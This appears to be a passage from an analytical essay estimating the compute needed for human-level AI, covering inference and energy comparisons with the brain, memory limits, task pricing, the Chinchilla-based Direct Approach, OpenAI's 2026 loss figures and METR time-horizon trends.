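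The formula leaves out the arithmetic for attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with earlier parts of the text. In older designs, attention took a lot of compute for long texts. DeepSeek's model largely avoids this problem. Going from 4,000 tokens of text to a million raises its compute per new token by only a quarter, if low-precision operations count for less than full-precision ones.

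Estimating two FLOP per active parameter causes a larger error for newer models that run some of their layers more than once per token. According to Willison's weblog (2026), Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, and GLM-5.4 also repeats a group of layers. Both models were released in November 2026. The estimate is too low for such models, by a factor of up to three for Inkling.

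The number of parameters is also a poor guide to what a model can do. In August 2026, Willison reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored one point below GLM-5.2 on an index that combines many tests. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active. If the Qwen model uses all its parameters for every token, as its predecessor did, it needs 28 times less storage than GLM-5.2 but only a third less arithmetic per token. It may save less than that per answer, because Willison found that it produced far too much reasoning by default.

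### Reasoning before the answer

Current models often generate long reasoning before they reply, and users may never see it. In Guo and colleagues' vision tests, models averaged about 4,000 tokens per question, which would take ten minutes to say aloud.

This greatly changes the running compute, because a model that keeps up with a person must finish its reasoning in the time the person would take. For a model the size of Kimi K3, 4,000 tokens take 8.3 × 10^14 FLOP. The table shows the running compute needed for different amounts of reasoning and time. The largest amount of reasoning, 10,400 tokens, is the average for Gemini-3.8-flash in the same tests.

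| What the model does | Tokens | Time allowed | Running compute (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks without reasoning first | 400 | 1 minute | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Reasons briefly | 4,000 | 10 seconds | 8 × 10^13 |
| Reasons at length | 10,400 | 10 seconds | 2 × 10^14 |
| Reasons briefly, at the speed of a glance | 4,000 | 1 second | 8 × 10^14 |

With reasoning included, the same model needs 60 to 600 times as much compute as it does for talking, which raises the estimate to the range of Moravec's 10^14 and Carlsmith's 10^15. The speed in the last row may be unachievable in practice, however much hardware is used, because a model generates its tokens one after another and 4,000 a second is very fast for a single answer.

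It isn't clear how much of this reasoning the questions require. A person can see whether a car will fit a parking space without talking it through, so the model may be using text to make up for weak vision. The higher figures are best read as what current models use on tasks they are poorly suited to.

### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp compares people and models by energy instead of FLOP. A brain running on 20 watts uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules per word at 200 words a minute. The review takes published measurements of energy per token for 12 language models running on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 data-centre chips, and doubles them to get the energy per word. The models used clearly less than 6 joules per word.

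During that minute, the brain also keeps the body alive, watches the room and listens. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole 20 watts anyway, reasoning that a brain can't switch these processes off. That is a fair way to estimate the energy a person uses to produce a word, but it does not show that language processing alone takes 6 joules per word. If language used a tenth of the brain's energy, the figure would fall to 0.6 joules.

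The result is also surprising because most chips still use more energy per operation than the brain. Olin-Ammentorp counts the spikes arriving at synapses, much as Carlsmith did, and estimates that the brain performs 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second, or 3.5 to 35 trillion per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in a survey fall below that range, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach it.

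Both results can be true because the models do fewer operations per word. A spoken word lasts about 0.3 seconds, during which the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 synaptic operations. Kimi K3 uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for two tokens, 50 to 500 times fewer. This ratio is rough because a synaptic operation is not the same as a FLOP. But it suggests that the models' advantage comes from doing less arithmetic per word, and long reasoning removes that advantage.

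Suppose a person thinks for ten seconds and then answers in 20 words. The brain uses 200 joules for the thinking and 120 for the talking. A model that generates 4,000 tokens of reasoning and 40 tokens of answer must use less than 0.08 joules per token to match this total. To match the brain on talking alone, it could use up to 3 joules per token. Comparing energy per spoken word therefore doesn't test whether models meet the lower limit.

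### Memory and the need for many users

The energy figures also depend on serving many users at once. For every token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic units. An H100 can move about 3.3 terabytes a second, so it can read a 10-billion-parameter model that occupies 10 gigabytes about 330 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most 330 tokens a second. Generating them takes 6.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the roughly 10^15 FLOP/s the chip can perform.

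Operators avoid this waste by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that one pass through memory serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as:

E = (m × b + k) / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for moving the parameters, and m is the energy each request adds. With one request the energy per token is m + k, and with a hundred it is m + k/100. Larger batches reduce the energy per token until k/b is negligible, but each user waits longer between tokens. A brain is efficient with a batch of one, whereas a 600-watt chip has to produce 100 words a second, the output of 30 people talking at once, to get down to 6 joules per word.

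Someone who wanted to run a single artificial mind would need much more hardware than the FLOP/s figure implies. Kimi K3, for example, needs about 1/700 of an H100's arithmetic capacity to talk at human speed. But Willison gives the size of the downloadable model as 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes 20 H100s. Together these chips could perform 14,000 times the arithmetic the conversation requires. Carlsmith's estimates assume ample memory, but in this case memory almost entirely determines how many chips are needed.

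The gap could be even wider if a human-level system had to store as much as the brain does. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 4.7 bits each, a measure of how finely synapses vary in strength, and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 systems in the survey holds 288 gigabytes, which is 200 to 2,000 times less.

Zheng and Meister make a similar calculation of the brain's capacity, about 50 terabytes, but argue that people never need nearly that much. The human genome contains at most 0.8 gigabytes of information. A person who memorised 10 bits every second for a hundred years would add less than 4 gigabytes. The total of about 5 gigabytes is 10,000 times smaller than the capacity of the synapses, and 300 times smaller than Kimi K3.

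The argument assumes that nothing gets into the brain faster than 10 bits per second, but one objection is that people absorb a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes changed the wiring of the visual cortex but taught the brain only that edges fall within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about 2 bits. This is a good answer for such simple statistics, but it is less convincing for skills such as riding a bicycle or recognising a voice, where nobody has counted the bits. Even if the total is right, the brain may spread the information over many synapses so that it can use it quickly, and a machine might have to do the same. Still, the 59 to 590 terabytes look more like an upper limit than a requirement.

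Remembering recent events takes much less memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores a record of the text it is processing, and the part of this record that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token. The model can handle at most a million tokens, or about 42 hours of speech, and at that length this part takes up less than a gigabyte.

Learning is a harder problem, though it takes only modestly more arithmetic. Training takes about three times as much compute as running on the same text, so Kimi K3 would need about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to talk and learn at human speed. But training on each new experience does not reliably produce the right changes. Olin-Ammentorp reports that no method yet lets a language model efficiently update only the relevant parameters, as the brain appears to do, so developers retrain on huge amounts of data instead. By the review's estimate, training a model with just 10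 billion parameters takes as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

### What a day of expert work costs

Conversation is an odd test of general ability, because people mostly pay experts to solve problems. The price of AI services can be used to estimate the compute needed for problem-solving, even when a developer keeps a model's size secret. The calculation below is illustrative, and several of its inputs could be off by a factor of ten.

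*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. One problem is to calculate a property of a black hole in four dimensions, which requires finding a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapting its equations and solving them numerically. This took one of that paper's authors about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days.

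The AI agents could search the web and write programs, but got no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. It seemed to have missed several more until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. The whole run cost $116.28, or $2.33 per problem.

To turn dollars into compute, suppose that a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, such as an H100, rents for $3 an hour. Then $2.33 pays for 0.78 chip-hours. An expert's working day is eight hours, so the chip could get through about ten such problems in that time, and each expert corresponds to about a tenth of a chip:

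(0.78 chip-hours / 8 hours) × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 10^14 FLOP/s

This matches Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, but the agreement is a coincidence, because the result moves with every assumption:

| Assumption changed | Compute per expert (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| None | 10^14 |
| The chip rents for $1.50 an hour | 2 × 10^14 |
| The chip rents for $6 an hour | 5 × 10^13 |
| Half the price covers profit and other costs | 5 × 10^13 |
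| The chip runs at a third of its peak speed | 3 × 10^13 |
| The chip runs at 2% of its peak speed | 2 × 10^12 |
| The expert needs only two hours | 4 × 10^14 |
| The expert needs three working days | 3 × 10^13 |

A speed of 2% may look too pessimistic, but an open-weight model in the same test supports something like it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems. It wrote 23.02 million tokens and read 12.84 million new ones, and since we know its active parameters, we can count the arithmetic directly:

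2 × (16 × 10^9 × 23.02 × 10^6 + 8 × 10^9 × 12.84 × 10^6) ≈ 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP

The run used 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP per problem, or 6.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s if spread over an eight-hour day. Counting only the 27 problems solved, rather than all 50, raises the rate to 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The run cost $37.42, so each dollar bought about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP. At $3 an hour, a dollar rents a chip for 20 minutes, in which it could perform 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about 50 times as much.

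Kimi K3's prices support the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists them as $15 per million tokens written and $3 per million new tokens read. At 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a dollar buys 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP of writing or 7 × 10^16 FLOP of reading. That is 1% to 6% of the computation a dollar would buy by renting chips and running them at full speed. The difference covers the seller's margin, the time chips spend waiting on memory or idle, and the company's other expenses.

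If OpenAI's prices bear a similar relation to its compute, GPT-6-Astra used 3 × 10^16 to 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP per problem. Spread over the expert's day, that is about 10^12 to 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Token counts provide a check that doesn't depend on prices. Over the 50 problems, Astra wrote 0.92 million tokens and read 2.93 million new ones. Even if it used a trillion parameters for every token, nearly ten times as many as Kimi K3, it would have needed only about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The figure of 10^14 FLOP/s is therefore better read as the chip capacity that the money could rent, and Astra probably performed 20 to 100 times less arithmetic than that.

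Compute estimates based on price can also be too low if a company sells below cost. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 for a subscription that covered two runs of another model, GLM 5.3. The same tokens would have cost $683 at the seller's standard rates. An estimate based on the subscription price would have been almost four times lower for the same computation.

The choice of problems probably matters more than any of this. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems with definite, easily checked answers, and describe the typical one as a routine application of a known technique. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics tests, cautions that a correct number does not show that the argument behind it is valid. A physicist also has to decide which question is worth asking and turn it into something that can be calculated. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are poor at swapping a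 problem that proves too hard for a simpler one that is just as interesting, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. The $2.33 is the cost of a late stage of research, and nobody knows how much it would cost to run a machine that could do the earlier stages well.

Machines are also better suited to long calculations, and an expert working on one of these physics problems spends much of the day on algebra and programming that an agent finishes quickly. Questions about a briefly seen scene are easier for people. This is why a model can do an expert's day of physics on the equivalent of a few times 10^12 FLOP/s, while a model of Kimi K3's size that reasons through 4,000 tokens would need 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s to answer as quickly as a person can after a glance.

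## How much training compute do scaling laws imply?

The figures for language models so far cover only the compute needed to run finished systems. The compute needed to train them rises steeply as developers push a model to predict text more accurately. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this relationship to estimate how much training compute a language model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a person's. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls the method the Direct Approach because it extrapolates from measurements of language models without relying on a comparison with the brain.

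Their target was transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They assumed that a model able to do scientific research would qualify. This standard is narrower than human-level AI because it covers only work that a person can deliver in writing.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. After the words "I really like", for example, it assigns a probability to "chocolate" and to every other possible next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss on each token in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. The loss per token is the average over a long text, measured in nats.

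The loss can't reach zero, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second and third terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Epoch AI's description of its forecasting model lists A as 306, which would roughly halve the compute figures below.

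The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.08 and the third is 0.16, so the formula predicts a loss about 0.25 nats above E.

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, three times the two FLOP needed to run the model, so the training compute is:

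C ≈ 6ND

For Chinchilla this is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and a developer who always keeps to that balance gets:

L − E ∝ C^(−0.154)

Because the exponent is very small, halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much compute, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 3 million times as much. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that better algorithms have lowered the compute needed at every level of quality but have not made compute rise any less steeply as loss falls.

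### How quickly could a judge tell the difference?

It is hard to tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can do research. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore imagine an ideal judge who reads a text without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it. The judge knows exactly how probable each token would be in either case. If a person would write the next token with a probability of 20% and the model with 10%, the judge doubles the odds that a person wrote the text.

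When the text is human, the logarithm of those odds rises by an average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token. This divergence equals the model's loss, L, minus the entropy of human text, E, which is the unpredictability that no model could remove. The judge's evidence therefore builds up at an average rate of L − E per token.

Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 nats per token. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, so a judge who starts from even odds needs about:

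ln(100) / 0.01 ≈ 460 tokens

That is roughly 350 words. With Chinchilla's excess of 0.25, the same judge would need only 19 tokens.

Human judges are much slower than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence in each token by a constant "slowdown" factor, as if a person noticed only a fixed fraction of it. With a slowdown of 50, a person needs 23,000 tokens to reach a judgment that takes the ideal judge 460. The two proposed measuring the factor by having people try to tell a model's output from human work and comparing their speed with the ideal judge's. Without such data, Epoch AI polled its staff and settled on a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of about 290. Barnett also suggested estimating the factor from how long a passage Chinchilla could write before it became incoherent. Someone who thought it could manage a tweet but not a short blog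 post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50.

The number of tokens the judge needs must exceed the length of the task. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate this with a chess program that a grandmaster can identify only after 250 moves on average. Most games end long before that, so the program should play about as well as a grandmaster. For research, they used the length of a scientific paper as a guide. The average paper in 2014 had 8.4 pages, which Epoch AI converts to about 5,600 tokens. The required length is uncertain too, so they gave it a 15th percentile of about 3,100 tokens, a median of about 21,000 (nearly four average papers) and an 85th percentile of about 142,000.

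The last step is to infer equal competence from indistinguishable writing. If the model's papers contained weaker reasoning than those of real scientists, a good judge could identify them by that weakness. So a model whose papers the judge can't identify must be at least as competent as the scientists. A competent model could still be distinguishable, just as a program can play Go superbly in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's.

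### From tokens to FLOP

We can now work out the training run behind the example of 0.01 nats. The best balance between the two penalties gives the second term 0.0045 nats and the third 0.0055. Solving for the size of the model and the amount of text gives:

N = (406.4 / 0.0045)^(1/0.34) ≈ 3.7 × 10^14 parameters

D = (410.7 / 0.0055)^(1/0.28) ≈ 2.6 × 10^17 tokens

C = 6ND ≈ 6 × 10^32 FLOP

A million chips, each running at a full 10^15 FLOP/s, would take about 18,000 years to perform this much computation. The training would also require so much text that everyone alive would have to talk nonstop for about 16 weeks, at 150 words a minute, to produce it.

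For other cases, the permitted excess loss is the slowdown times ln(100), divided by the number of tokens. The table shows the training compute this implies for several text lengths and for the median, 15th and 85th percentiles of the slowdown:

| Text length (tokens) | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 53 | Slowdown of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | 4 × 10^31 | 8 × 10^26 | 10^22 |
| 5,600 (average paper) | 2 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^23 |
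| 21,000 | 10^37 | 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 142,000 | 3 × 10^42 | 5 × 10^37 | 9 × 10^32 |

The compute estimates span 20 orders of magnitude. A slower judge makes the target easier because the model can make more mistakes before the judge notices. With a slowdown of 290, training a model to write an average paper would take about as much compute as training Chinchilla did. Chinchilla could not do a scientist's work, so that combination of inputs must be wrong.

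The estimates also depend on how confident the judge must be before deciding. In Barnett and Besiroglu's chart, the judge stops at 90% confidence, which requires an average of only (2 × 0.9 − 1) × ln(9), or 1.76 nats, of evidence. A judge who stops sooner is harder to fool for the length of a paper, so this change alone raises every figure in the table about 500-fold.

With that standard and the median inputs, the formula gives about 10^35 FLOP. If the slowdown and text length vary independently over the stated ranges, the middle 70% of results runs from about 10^28 to 10^42. The published distribution was so wide that its axis ran from 10^5 to 10^65 FLOP. Some of the probability fell below 10^25, which training runs had reached by 2023 without producing transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted the distribution accordingly. They described the result as highly preliminary.

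Barnett's own judgement was narrower, with a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP and a hard upper bound of about 10^40, assuming 2022 algorithms. That bound is close to the 7 × 10^39 FLOP that the formula gives for an average paper and an ideal judge with no slowdown, at odds of 100 to 1.

Epoch AI considered the method an upper bound and wanted a central estimate, so it later adjusted the results further. It moved every result two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 on a logarithmic scale, which turns a requirement of 10^35 into about 10^32. The fraction was a judgement, and no measurement supports it. In a 2024 walk-through of the method, Convergence Analysis found that other plausible values for the slowdown and the text length in Epoch AI's forecasting model could move the median date for transformative AI a few decades later.

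### Is the result really an upper bound?

The estimate is arguably an upper bound because nobody needs perfect imitation. A model trained to copy scientists must also learn their turns of phrase, favourite citations and typing errors, all of which count towards the loss. Some other method might produce equally good research with far less compute. Epoch AI still thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that large models trained to predict text remained the dominant kind of AI.

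This argument applies to the compute actually needed for imitation. The calculated figure could be too low if the formula underestimates that amount, and E is the formula's least reliable term. Hoffmann and colleagues inferred E from how the loss flattened out in their own models, rather than measuring the entropy of human text. Those models could use only a limited stretch of preceding text for each prediction. A better design might reach a loss below E, in which case E is higher than the entropy and the judge has more evidence than the formula accounts for.

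Very small errors in E change the compute estimate substantially. For an average paper and a slowdown of 53, the allowed excess loss is 0.044 nats. If E is 0.02 above the true entropy, an error of about 1%, only 0.024 remains for the two penalties, and the compute rises more than 50-fold. If E is 0.044 too high, models that follow this scaling law can never reach the target. If E is 0.02 too low, the compute falls to about a twelfth.

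The constants in DeepMind's formula are less certain than they first appeared. In April 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and other researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a chart and found that the published formula did not fit it. As Convergence Analysis recounts, the formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points to reach the precision it claimed, and it probably had about 400. The new fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With those constants, reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes 3 × 10^30 FLOP, about 200 times less than with the original constants. The estimate for the average paper with a slowdown of 53 falls from 4 × 10^28 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

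The two fits' estimates of E differ by 0.13 nats, which is 13 times the excess loss in the worked example. Their predictions are much closer for models of the size that DeepMind trained. But the worked example requires a training run about a billion times larger than Chinchilla's, and nobody can check whether the same curve continues that far. Convergence Analysis ran Epoch AI's code with the new constants and got earlier dates for transformative AI.

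### Imitating papers and doing research

The excess loss measures how quickly evidence builds up when a person wrote the text, but a reader of the model's papers is judging text the model wrote. In that case, the rate depends on how improbable the model's tokens would be for a person, and the two rates can be very different.

A low loss does not guarantee a long convincing text. A model could match human writers perfectly except that one token in every hundred is gibberish. It would give each human token 99% of the correct probability, so its excess loss would be −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. By the formula, an ideal judge should need 460 tokens to identify it, and a person with a slowdown of 53 should need 24,000. But anyone could spot it within a page, and an average paper would contain about 56 pieces of gibberish. Real systems can avoid much of this by never choosing very improbable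 tokens.

Most tokens in a paper have little to do with whether the research is good. Suppose a model writes perfect papers except that, at the one step that matters, it gives the right result only a hundredth of the probability a scientist would. This adds 4.6 nats to the loss for the whole paper, or 0.0008 nats per token. The permitted excess of 0.044 nats per token leaves room for 53 such failures per paper. An ideal judge would catch them, but applying the slowdown means assuming a judge who overlooks nearly all the evidence. A large slowdown therefore weakens the inference from indistinguishable writing to equal competence, on which the upper bound depends. Peer reviewers may do better than the constant factor suggests, since they look hardest at the steps that matter.

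Research also involves choosing questions, running experiments and discarding failures, and little of this appears in the finished paper. A model could write a convincing paper around made-up data, and no reader could detect this from the text alone. Barnett acknowledged the gap. He meant the method to show when models would reason reliably over long stretches, and thought whether such models would quickly transform science was a separate question.

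### The loss data of 2026

Outsiders knew little about the losses of leading commercial models until November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gave figures for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. The figures are log-perplexities, another name for the loss per token, measured on samples of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training.

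GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. By late 2026, OpenAI's models had gone below 0.8. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics and began getting solutions once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the geometric mean of the probability a model gives to the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%.

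Pachocki expects more new abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he also stressed that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The Direct Approach was an attempt to predict this. OpenAI's figures give some support to the idea that a lower loss brings greater ability, but they match each loss to an ability only after the ability has been observed.

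We also can't put these losses into the Chinchilla formula. Code is more predictable than ordinary web text, so the constants would be different, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, E. Assuming the exponent of 0.154 holds for code, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about six times as much compute if E is 0.3, but about 270 times as much if E is 0.65.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law with steady growth in compute, the yearly fall should instead get smaller, because each year's growth removes the same percentage of the excess loss.

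The acceleration does not refute the scaling law, because the law does not predict dates. Compute may have grown faster, or OpenAI may have found better algorithms or data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, favours an ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing capacity within a few months. OpenAI similarly credits mainly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only in part.

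The measurements could also explain part of the contrast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. If the newer method uses fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well. This would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the change of pace. The newsletter also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact and OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

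Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from compute. As published, the data cannot be used to test the extrapolation that the Direct Approach relies on.

### Training that goes beyond imitation

The loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models, and stressed that the measure misses this second stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives these figures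 for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

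The Direct Approach leaves out reinforcement learning, which can also make a model more capable. This fits the claim that its estimate is an upper bound, because a developer who adds reinforcement learning can stop pretraining well before the model imitates people perfectly. 6ND also understates the total compute used to train a modern system, because it doesn't count reinforcement learning.

### Comparison with real training runs

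The largest training runs are still far below Barnett's central range. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them much less. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs with a public figure, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

With the original Chinchilla constants, a model trained on 10^26 FLOP has an excess loss of 0.11 nats. An ideal judge could identify it after 42 tokens, while a person with a slowdown of 53 would need about 2,200, less than half an average paper. But those constants describe the algorithms of 2022. If the compute needed for a given result has fallen three to six times a year since then, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to roughly 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP in 2022. This range includes the 4 × 10^28 that the table gives for an average paper at the median slowdown.

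The agreement is suggestive, but it depends on choosing one cell from a table whose estimates span 20 orders of magnitude. With the stricter 90% standard, the estimate in that cell would be about 2 × 10^31.

Mathematics provides a clearer test. OpenAI has not said how much compute went into its model that solved open mathematical problems, but the total cannot have been anywhere near 10^33 FLOP, which would have kept a million fast chips busy for tens of thousands of years. Even with a generous allowance for better algorithms, the total falls well short of the 10^35 FLOP that the median inputs give. The model solved the problems without first becoming indistinguishable from a mathematician, so the upper bound was loose for this kind of research. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can often check whether an answer or a proof is correct.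 In fields where results are harder to check, developers may have to rely more on imitation, and the compute needed could be closer to the bound.

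## How much training compute does progress on tasks imply?

A model's loss is only an indirect measure of what the model can do, so forecasters can also extrapolate from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that people can attempt too. They plot models' scores against training compute, extend the curve, and read off the compute at which it reaches the human score.

### Extending GPT-3's scores

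When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. Lukas Finnveden projected those scores to larger models in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero and the best possible result as 100%, then compared them with each model's loss. Scaling laws link loss to compute, so he could estimate the FLOP needed for each projected score. Scores on most benchmarks improved smoothly and at similar rates as the loss fell, but arithmetic scores did not.

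Suppose GPT-3 scores 60% on some test, people score 90%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so matching people would take three tenfold increases, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If each tenfold increase added only 7 points, it would take about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 20 times as much.

The estimate also depends on the choice of scaling law. The laws available in 2020 implied that most extra compute should go into larger models, but the Chinchilla work later showed that developers should have been adding much more text as well. A commenter on Finnveden's follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, overlaid the two sets of curves and estimated by eye that performance expected at 10^27 FLOP under the old laws would take only 10^25 FLOP under the new ones.

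Epoch AI tested this kind of forecast on past models in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* and found that compute predicted average scores moderately well and individual task scores less well. Finnveden's (2023) overview of *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* lists two later posts that compare his projections with the results of newer models, up to GPT-4.

However, models reach the top of a benchmark like this soon after it appears, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes. By 2018, language models had passed the human score on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. The compute at which a curve reaches the human score on such a test may therefore be far less than human-level AI needs.

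### Measuring tasks in human time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, a scale that could cover both easy and hard tests. Their suite combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours. They found that the time a task takes a person strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

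METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and times them. They earned extra for speed or success and had at most eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. Ignoring the people who failed makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. On the other hand, the professionals start without background on the project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day.

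The agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In its simplest form, the probability of success on a task of length t is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a ten-hour task, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

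The table combines that page's figures with others from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
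| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but recent growth has been faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal gives 3.6 months for recent models, which is tenfold growth a year. Forecasters who extended the older trend underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September.

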